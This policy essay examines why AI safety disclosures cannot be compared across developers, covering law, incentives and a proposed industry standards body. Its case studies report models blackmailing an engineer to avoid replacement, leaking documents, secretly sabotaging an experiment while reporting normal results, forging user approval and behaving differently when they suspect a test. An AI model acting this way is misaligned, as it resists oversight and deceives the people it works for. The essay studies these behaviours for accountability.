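Nobody can standardise a measurement that researchers don't yet know how to make. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is the case for the risk that humans lose control of AI, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model behave better or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra also finds companies' claims too general to verify or disprove, and says no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

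Cotra therefore thinks that plans to verify and audit safety claims put the cart before the horse. The more urgent need is for much more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies do to manage it. Outside investigators should work like scientists, testing hypotheses in varied ways and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from each other. They find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so their researchers read rivals' system cards, which seldom contain enough detail to copy a method.
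- Scientists outside the companies could help to write the standards. They would gain less than company employees from faster development, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- Readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, uses it as an example. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

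This explains why developers have no agreed test for loss of control, but it explains less well why simpler information is missing. A developer can state how many times it ran a test, or whether its safeguards were on, without a theory of deception. Capability benchmarks have a longer history than tests of behaviour. Yet when Reuel and colleagues audited a set of entries, most of them about capability, nearly all lacked a basic detail needed to reproduce them.

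Researchers still have to discover which fields matter, but that is a reason to revise a schema often rather than to wait for the science to mature. A schema written before anyone knew that models can recognise tests would have had no field for test awareness, and readers might have trusted comparisons that they should have doubted. Waiting also slows the science, which advances faster when researchers can combine results from different labs. Cotra wants shared standards eventually, and also asks for detailed publication, which would supply much of what a common schema needs.

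### Different aims

Developers may also measure different faults because they want different things from their models. Each company writes its own specification, and a test of whether a model follows one company's rules may be irrelevant to another. The AI Disclosures Project's *I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025) gives persuasiveness as an example. Current disclosures treat it as a risk to reduce, but a company that earned its money from advertising would probably want more of it, and would have little reason to help write a standard that counted it as a fault.

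Companies with different aims can still report in a common format, as they do in accounting. One firm may pursue growth and another profit, but both use the same kinds of financial statement. As the AI Disclosures Project points out, investors can see from these statements which strategy a firm has chosen and decide for themselves whether it is a good one. AI companies could similarly report a neutral rate of persuasion, even if one presented a high figure as a success and another as a failure.

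Developers also agree that many behaviours are faults. No company wants its model to invent test results or use a stranger's password. OpenAI and Anthropic both test for dishonesty about coding work but define and count it differently, and different aims can't explain the discrepancy.

Companies' different aims probably affect which behaviours they report, but these aims explain few of the differences in how companies measure them. Each developer will prefer a shared list that matches what it already tries to prevent. Anthropic, for example, measures "wet blanket" responses because it considers them a fault. A company that had never thought about them would have to build a new test for a problem it might not recognise.

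### Candour and silence

Publishing an unflattering result can bring bad press, which a company that discloses little may avoid. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's frontier AI bill, warns that uneven detail in model cards can make some models falsely appear safer than others. Readers may conclude that a model whose card lists three faults is better than one whose card lists thirty, although its developer may have looked less hard for faults.

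Anthropic told the committee that, without a law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic was arguing for the bill and had an interest in a mandate that binds its rivals, but that interest does not make its argument wrong.

Legal risk can also encourage vague disclosures. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which removes much of the danger for an honest company. Still, a cautious lawyer may prefer "the risk is low" to "the model deceived the monitor in 3 of 10,000 runs", because the specific claim is much easier to prove wrong.

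A well-known result in economics seems to imply that none of this should matter. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981, in separate papers, that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may disclose it even if nobody forces them to, which economists call unravelling. Suppose five labs have run the same test, and their models deceived users in 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% of tasks. Readers know the five rates, but not which lab has which. They assume that a lab that hasn't disclosed its rate has the average rate of all such labs.

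| Rates of the labs still silent | What readers assume about a silent lab | Labs that would look better if they published |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% | 5% | Those with 1% and 3% |
| 5%, 7%, 9% | 7% | The one with 5% |
| 7%, 9% | 8% | The one with 7% |
| 9% | 9% | None |

Each time the labs with better results publish, the average result among the remaining labs gets worse, which gives the best of those labs a reason to publish too. Only the lab with the worst result has nothing to gain from publishing, and by then readers can infer its result because it hasn't published.

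The argument holds only if labs can't lie, publishing takes little money or effort, and readers are suspicious of silence. Readers must also know that each lab has a result, and the results must be on one scale. System cards don't meet these last two conditions. A lab whose model deceives in 9% of coding tasks can design a different test, on which the rate is 1%, and publish that result instead. Readers can't rank the 1% against another lab's 3% on the coding test. They also can't treat the missing coding result as bad news, because as far as they know, the lab never ran that test.

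Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose that rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and that each lab has a 50% chance of never having run the test. Labs with rates below about 5.9% will publish, and those with higher rates will stay silent. About 71% of the silent labs have no result, and their average rate is 5%. The other 29% are hiding rates that average 7.9%. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume the weighted average:

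0.71 × 5% + 0.29 × 7.9% ≈ 5.9%

If a lab publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether its rate on a test is 9% or 5.9%. The lab would lose this protection if every lab had to run the test, or at least mark it "not tested" or "tested but withheld". Labs that expect to do badly therefore have a reason to resist a shared scale, because it would let readers draw conclusions from a missing result.

The length of current system cards is evidence against this explanation. Anthropic published a 210-page card that describes its model forging a user's approval, and OpenAI published the rate at which Astra misbehaves in coding work. Companies that wanted to hide their faults would be unlikely to publish such details. But a company can publish its model's rate of misbehaviour without much fear that readers will use it to show that a rival's model is better, because the rival counts something else.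 METR's assessment fits this pattern, since four companies shared confidential information for a public report that avoided comparing them.

This explanation therefore predicts long cards that nobody can compare. But companies would also produce such cards if each wrote its own report without thinking about the others, so the cards alone can't show that companies avoid comparison on purpose.

### Justified secrecy

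Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Published test questions may end up in the next model's training data, and the details of a biological test might help someone build a weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, has proposed rules for reporting on biology safety tests of AI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about a test into three tiers. For some items, the tier may depend on the test's result.

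| Who should receive it | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question and field; general methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; who took part; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of the threat\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of the results\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
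| Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

The public tier contains most of what a reader needs for a comparison. The main exception is how testers enhanced the model, for example with extra training or scaffolding, which can change a score considerably. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many experts wanted this information public, but there was too little agreement to put it in that tier. It suggests that developers might publish a rough version, such as the hours they spent enhancing the model.

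If a test shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the potentially harmful information private. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Both rules are sensible for security, but together they mean that the more dangerous a model is, the less detail readers would get about it. An attentive reader might also infer a bad result from the missing detail, so withholding it would hide the method better than the finding.

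Hazardous detail is much less of a problem for most tests of behaviour. Knowing how often a model lies about finished coding work doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Models could still be trained on published scenarios, but a company can withhold the scenarios and publish the number of runs, the safeguards and the scoring rule. Where even those are sensitive, it can give them to a trusted intermediary, as the AI Disclosures Project suggests and as STREAM recommends for dangerous details. Secrecy is a good reason to mark a few fields as withheld, but it doesn't explain why developers have no common list of fields.

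### Laws that leave the form open

A legislature could create a shared standard by prescribing a format for disclosures. *California SB 53* (2025) calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its opening findings because not all developers report consistently. The sections that follow make reporting mandatory but standardise very little of it.

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the date the law took effect. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, containing:

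- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. They may put these summaries in a system card. The law encourages them to follow industry best practices but does not require it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

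The law also deals mostly with catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't cover flattery or most lies by models. It does require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. One kind is clearly behavioural. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so even the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not qualify.

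An incident report has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary without the companies' names, so outsiders won't be able to compare developers by their incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires much the same information as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The transparency report includes the release date, languages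 and types of output, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and New York's incident reports have the same four fields as California's.

New York's law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). If that power extends to the contents of reports, the office could add fields without a new law, which could affect comparability. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend changes to the definitions that determine which models and developers that state's law covers.

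The EU's Code of Practice goes further in setting a format. Companies that provide general-purpose models can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists licensing, technical specifications, uses, datasets, computing power and energy among the entries. Companies have to keep the form for at least ten years. It describes what a model is and how the company made it, but contains little about how the model behaves.

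Few people will see a completed copy of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Those companies get their items without having to ask, but the authorities have to request theirs and state a legal basis and a purpose. All recipients must keep the information confidential.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and requires a second document, the Model Report, which is the closest of these documents to a standard for behaviour. In it, the developer describes the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, the principles the model is meant to follow, the tests and their scoring, and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. But the developer chooses the tests, categories and denominators. The full report goes to the AI Office, and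 the public gets a summary at most.

| | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | Basic facts; summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Tests, conditions, categories, denominators, layout | The public, except for redactions | In force |
| SB 53, incident report | Four fields | How to describe and count incidents | The state; the public gets anonymous totals from 2027 | In force |
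| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, unless the new office adds rules | Much the same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU Model Documentation Form | A standard form, mostly about how the company built the model | Nearly everything about behaviour | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | In use by signatories |
| EU Model Report | The topics to cover, including tendencies and test methods | Which behaviours and tests; how to count | The AI Office; a public summary at most | In use by signatories; the Commission can enforce the Act's underlying duties |

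California's legislators left so much open partly because they narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internally used models confidential. Even Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised it for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

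SB 53 also leaves the form of disclosures to companies on principle. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies choose their own methods and has public bodies check their claims. But evidence from several companies is less useful to a legislature if nobody can compare it, so the freedom over form works against the law's purpose.

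The law is partly responsible for the lack of a shared standard. Legislators can't prescribe a list of behaviours or a threshold for acceptable deception until experts agree on one, so those gaps can be attributed to the young science or the companies' opposition. But legislators could have required companies to report the number of runs and the safeguards in place without waiting for that agreement. California prescribed a field for supported languages and could have added fields for these just as easily.

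More recent proposals focus on measures other than a shared reporting standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill that OpenAI backs, would require labs to embed outside evaluators, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. California's newest proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Evaluators with such access could learn much more than the public does now, but those at different companies would still need a common way to report their findings.

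### The case against a mandated format

Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure mandates burden start-ups the most. A law that punishes errors forces a company to check every statement. A large company can spread that work over its lawyers, policy staff and auditors, while a start-up may not have even one lawyer. If every state wrote its own rules, a small company might have to produce several different reports about one model. Perault wrote it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the burden on start-ups is real.

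Legislators can reduce the cost of a shared format for small firms by setting a threshold. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so few start-ups will ever have to meet them. Three business groups objected to this threshold in a joint letter to California's legislature. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of a powerful model and argued that the law should cover risky models whatever the size of the company. Exempting small firms also makes comparisons between developers less complete.

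Perault also raises a constitutional objection. US courts are most willing to uphold compulsory commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court ruled against two California requirements, one that companies assess the risks their products pose to children and one that social media companies report on their moderation policies. Perault expects compulsory predictions about AI risk to fail in the same way.

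If that is right, it counts much more against opinions, such as "The risk of sabotage is low", than against facts, such as "The model claimed to have run a test that it had not run in 12 of 5,000 tasks". The second example is factual only if the category describes conduct and not motive. Counts of narrowly defined, neutrally named behaviours would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than the summaries of catastrophic risk that California already requires.

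Perault, a leading critic of mandates, still proposes a short compulsory fact sheet for base models. It would list items such as the release date, supported languages and perhaps results on well-established benchmarks. Governments could give basic guidelines on presentation so that consumers could compare models. The disagreement is therefore about which facts the sheet should include.

The benchmarks on that list show the danger of fixing a standard too early. By the time a test is well established, most new models may get nearly full marks on it. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests for this reason. If a law had required them, companies would still be publishing scores that no longer distinguish models, and might have had less time for better tests. A law can avoid this by specifying the fields to report and leaving the choice of tests to a body that can revise it quickly. But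 someone has to keep the body's list up to date, and companies may still put most of their effort into the tests on it.

Another argument is that good standards grow out of practice. The AI Disclosures Project compares two attempts to connect the world's computers. Most governments and Europe's telephone monopolies backed OSI, a thorough design with seven layers. A loose community of researchers built the internet on a few simple rules that they extended over time, and those rules became the standard. Road rules took decades to become uniform, and American companies began to develop common accounting principles only after the stock market crash of 1929. The project concludes that AI disclosures should start with a minimal set that can evolve.

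The advice to start small is sound, but the examples are weaker evidence that a standard will emerge without pressure. A computer that ignored the internet's rules couldn't connect, and a driver on the wrong side of the road risks a collision, so everyone gains by following the same rules as others. A developer that uses its own format for a system card loses nothing obvious, and it may gain if a common format would have shown its model to be worse. Accounting is closer to this situation, and there the US government intervened before practice had settled. Within five years of the 1929 crash, Congress had passed laws requiring companies with publicly traded shares to report to investors, and had created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce them.

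### A standards body run by the developers

In 2026 the largest developers began to discuss a standards body of their own. According to Rubio-Licht, the talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The essay proposed a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on September 15 that the biggest companies were working on such a body.

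*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies then went ahead alone. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

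The details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments
- accrediting auditors

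The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments.

Rules for incident reports would be an advance if they specified how to count an incident and what to call it. Nothing reported so far indicates that the body would set similar rules for test results, which make up most of a system card. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a way to tell affected people about failures, a duty to fix those failures, and clear responsibilities. Without these, Bogen warned, testing could become "a checkbox exercise".

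The comparison with FINRA is also incomplete. FINRA answers to the SEC, and brokers can't simply leave when they dislike a rule. The AI body would have no government supervisor, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. A company that expected to look bad under its rules could stay out. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry instead that the founders could write standards that keep competitors out, especially developers of open models. A standard for reporting would pose less of this risk than a standard for releasing models, because a small developer can fill in a form more easily than pass an expensive audit.

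### Which explanations carry most

The five explanations account for different gaps. Companies can't compare their overall judgements of risk mainly because the science is young. Even with complete data, experts would disagree about what a low rate of deception in tests implies about a much more capable model. Different aims explain why some behaviours appear in one card but not another, and justified secrecy explains why details about dangerous tests are missing.

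Two companies can both publish success rates for prompt injection and still leave readers unsure whether the denominators match. Disagreement doesn't explain this, because the companies agree on what an attack is and that a successful one is bad. Nor does security, because stating the denominator would not help an attacker. The same is true of many small omissions. Publishing the number of runs would rarely embarrass a developer either. Developers most likely leave it out because nobody requires it and one company gains little by including it alone, since a comparison needs the same information from both.

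For these simple fields, the most important cause, and the easiest to fix, is probably that the law doesn't specify what form disclosures should take. Incentives matter more for results that would rank one company below another. Companies with good results would benefit from a shared scale, but those with bad results can refuse to join, and readers currently can't tell a refusal from a test that was never run. These incentives have kept a voluntary standard from emerging, and the law has not required one.

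The next year may provide better evidence. If the developers' body published a common schema with denominators and persuaded Meta to use it, the incentive to avoid comparison would look weaker. If New York's new office prescribed the basic fields and disclosures still could not be compared, the argument that the science is too young would look much stronger.

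## What researchers, journalists and regulators gain from comparable disclosures

Developers with bad results have reasons to avoid a shared scale, so introducing one would take a law or sustained pressure. That is worth the trouble only if readers would decide better as a result. The argument that they would has three premises:

- Researchers, journalists and regulators make decisions that depend on differences between developers.
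- They make mistakes when a difference comes from the reporting and not from the models.
- Comparable disclosures would correct those mistakes at an acceptable cost.

A journalist deciding whom to name in a headline needs to know how one developer differs from another. So does a researcher asking whether the industry has improved, or an official deciding which company to inspect first. Not every reader needs to compare developers, though. METR did not have to rank AI companies to ask whether agents might start a rogue deployment inside them. Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers use reports for different decisions, and they doubt that benchmark results mean much to investors or policymakers.

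### The blackmail headlines of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one group of tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

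Anthropic reported that Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

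Headlines named one company, as in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025). Both were accurate but could easily leave readers thinking that Opus 4 was unusually dangerous. The card's passage on blackmail reported that earlier Claude models blackmailed less often, but it didn't give their rates or cover other companies' models, so readers couldn't use it to confirm or correct that impression.

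In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) described a social media backlash against Anthropic and warned that other companies might disclose less to avoid the same treatment. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

In May, only Anthropic faced headlines about AI blackmail, because no other company had published a result. In June, Anthropic published results from testing 16 models in a similar scenario. GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%.

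### Sixteen models in one scenario

In the larger test, Anthropic had each model play Alex, an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests, but the company was moving towards a global outlook. An executive planned to replace Alex that day with a model that shared the new outlook. The emails revealed that the executive was having an affair. They also implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached.

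Anthropic closed off these alternatives partly so that misbehaviour would fall into a single category, which made the models easier to compare. Closing them off also made the scenario less like ordinary work. The table gives results for ten of the models, with 100 runs per model in each condition. The last column comes from a separate scenario in which a model could leak defence blueprints to a rival company.

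| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goals and threat of replacement | Blackmail: threat of replacement only | Leaking documents: conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
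| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Fortune (2025) reported the researchers as saying that the leading models all behaved similarly in this test. That fairly describes the first seven rows of the first column of results, but not the whole table. The middle column is the most comparable to the 84% result in the system card, because the replacement had the same goals as the model. In that column, Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of all 16 models, and GPT-4.1 never resorted to blackmail. Chance could explain the gap between Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the gap between Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The May headlines were therefore right that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail unusually readily, but any readers who took them to mean that only Claude would do this were mistaken.

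Comparable results corrected one mistake, but a journalist could now make another by writing that every model is equally bad. Reporting the conditions along with the rate would prevent this. None of the models resorted to blackmail when there was no threat and no conflict of goals.

The test has other limits. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, which probably raised Claude's rates relative to the others. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 0% to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. The rates also leave out some harmful conduct. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 exposed the executive's affair to his wife instead of threatening him, using an email disguised as an automated security alert.

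Anthropic also had an interest in showing that rivals' models did the same, although it published its code so that others could check. At the time, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. By the summer of 2026 there had been at least one related incident. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure the volunteer into accepting it.

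### What researchers could learn about the whole industry

Researchers might want to know whether AI models have become less willing to blackmail people since 2025. Claude models have, at least on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a rate of up to 96% for Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but those figures cover only one developer. Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers in 2026, but used new scenarios about sabotage, fraud and other misconduct, so their results can't extend the 2025 figures.

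If all developers repeated the same test on their models, researchers could investigate causes as well as trends. Suppose, in a fictitious example, that the blackmail rate fell from 80% to 0% for Claude and from 80% to 30% for other companies' models. Fifty points of Claude's fall would match the fall elsewhere, and researchers could look for the cause of the other 30 in what Anthropic did differently. They could use a similar comparison to study whether a new law changed how models behave. If the companies changed their tests, researchers couldn't separate these effects from the effects of the new tests.

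Comparable disclosures would also let researchers pool results on rare behaviour. In another fictitious example, five labs each run 2,000 coding tasks at ordinary reasoning effort and 2,000 at maximum effort. Each lab finds four false reports of finished work at ordinary effort and eight at maximum.

| | Ordinary effort | Maximum effort | Chance of a split at least this uneven if effort makes no difference |
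|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 4 | 8 | About 39% |
| All five labs | 20 | 40 | About 1% |

No lab could conclude much from its own results, but together they are good evidence that maximum effort leads to more false reports. This analysis requires less uniformity than a ranking because each lab compares its model with itself, so a strict scorer would raise both of its figures. Researchers would still need the counts and denominators at each setting, and the labs would have to mean roughly the same thing by a false report.

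### Checking a claim, spotting an outlier, setting a threshold

To check a developer's claim, a regulator has to repeat the test under the same conditions. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A regulator who repeated the test 2,000 times would expect three or four cases. Twelve cases would be unlikely to occur by chance, but the regulator couldn't yet say that the developer's claim was false. Astra falsified no labels when the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, so a small change in wording might account for the difference. The regulator would need the exact prompt and model version to rule that out.

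To spot an outlier, a regulator needs results for several developers' models on one test, but not necessarily many runs of each. In one scenario that Lynch and colleagues used, a model working at an AI company objected to an experiment that its managers had approved. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and reporting a normal result. Kimi K2.6 secretly intervened in one run, and the other ten models never did.

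With 20 runs, the 95% interval for Gemini's rate goes from about 34% to 74%, while a model with no cases could have a true rate of up to about 16%. The intervals don't overlap, so even a test this small can distinguish Gemini from a model with no cases. But the test can't put the other models in order, and Lynch and colleagues advise against using it to rank models.

They had also refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which may have made those models more likely to misbehave. Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the work secretly, so this probably doesn't fully explain Gemini's result. A regulator could reasonably ask Google about the result, but shouldn't impose a penalty on this evidence alone.

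Setting a threshold is the most demanding of these tasks. Suppose a regulator requires a deception rate below 1 in 1,000. A developer would need about 3,000 runs with no cases of deception to show this with 95% confidence. If the regulator made that the test, a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would comply with the limit but fail the test about 78% of the time. A fairer test would have more runs and allow a few cases.

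A regulator would also have to know how a rate in the test relates to real use. When Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Even if every developer ran the test identically, a limit of 5%, for example, would still be arbitrary. Comparable disclosures are therefore more useful for deciding which developers to investigate than for deciding what is safe.

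### One set of units for all three

These readers need different amounts of detail about the same finding. NTIA recommended in 2024 that developers offer information at several levels of depth, so that both the general public and experts can use it. The table applies that idea to the blackmail test.

| Reader | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | The behaviour, its rate, how other models did and the main limitation | Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional scenario with almost no other way to avoid replacement |
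| Regulator | Exact version and conditions, who ran and scored the test, anything withheld, and a way to repeat it | Anthropic ran the test; Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the transcripts, with help from a simple text search |
| Researcher | The code and the result of every run, with transcripts | The run in which Sonnet 3.6 wrote to the executive's wife |

If a company wrote a separate document for each audience, the figures could easily become inconsistent. Anthropic has published several blackmail rates for Opus 4 under different conditions, including 84% in the system card and 96% in the main version of the larger test. Both are correct, but someone who read about the 84% in May and the 96% in June might think the model had become worse. If companies published each figure with an identifier and its test conditions, a journalist could quote one and a researcher could find the transcripts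 behind it.

### When the number becomes a target

Running a shared test takes modest resources. Anthropic's comparison required 1,600 text-based runs for each condition it tried on all 16 models. A more serious problem is that developers may improve the published number without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic found that training a model on prompts very similar to the blackmail test significantly reduced the rate of blackmail but didn't improve results on a broader assessment kept separate from the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models. A buyer who saw only the blackmail rates would have thought Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 equally safe.

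In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test. This reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on similar scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on an older version of the broader assessment. Developers can therefore raise a score by improving the model more generally, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model has improved generally or only on scenarios like those in the test. A standard that required developers to publish results from a test they hadn't trained on would help readers distinguish the two.

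League tables give developers more reason to train models to do well on the test, and can mislead readers even if no developer does this. In the 2025 results, Qwen3-235B was among the models least likely to resort to blackmail but leaked documents in 76% of runs, while Sonnet 4 blackmailed in 79% and leaked in 17%. Any overall ranking of the two would depend on how much weight the compiler gave each fault.

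Phillip Leslie, an economist who studied restaurant grades, warned of two problems with a single grade for health insurers in an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). The grade wouldn't suit both a customer who wanted low prices and one who wanted the best care, and insurers might chase it even if its criteria were wrong for them. Reporting separate results for each AI behaviour avoids the first problem. Journalists could still combine the results into a league table, but readers could see what went into it.

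### Disclosure that changes little

A stronger objection is that disclosure often fails to change anything. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, which concerns training data, identifies three fallacies, each involving an overlooked gap between what a policy promises and what it achieves.

The specification gap is the difference between what a policy is meant to achieve and the information it requires companies to disclose. For example, people who want to know whether a company trained a model on their personal data need some way to search the dataset, but current policies require only general descriptions. Rules for reporting on model behaviour have a similar gap. If the goal is to help buyers choose the more honest model, requiring each developer to publish results from an honesty test of its own choosing won't achieve it. Comparable reports would narrow the gap if the rules were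 based on the decisions readers have to make.

Companies don't always follow disclosure rules, and nutrition labels, a common model for AI disclosures, show how large this enforcement gap can be. In random samples taken in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. A standard format doesn't help shoppers if the numbers in it are wrong, though these figures don't measure whether labels improved anyone's diet.

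Behaviour is easier to check than training data in one respect, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. They can't use such tests to verify results from internal monitoring, such as Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Regulators would have to inspect the records behind those figures, or appoint someone to do so.

The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing what people do. Readers may not understand the information, as with the 50 disclosure forms involved in a US federal home loan. They may also have no better alternative, which was nearly true of the leading models in the main blackmail test. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After the US required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting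 it than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly disclose only that its model "may deceive users". Such a warning would protect the developer less if it also had to report a count of such cases.

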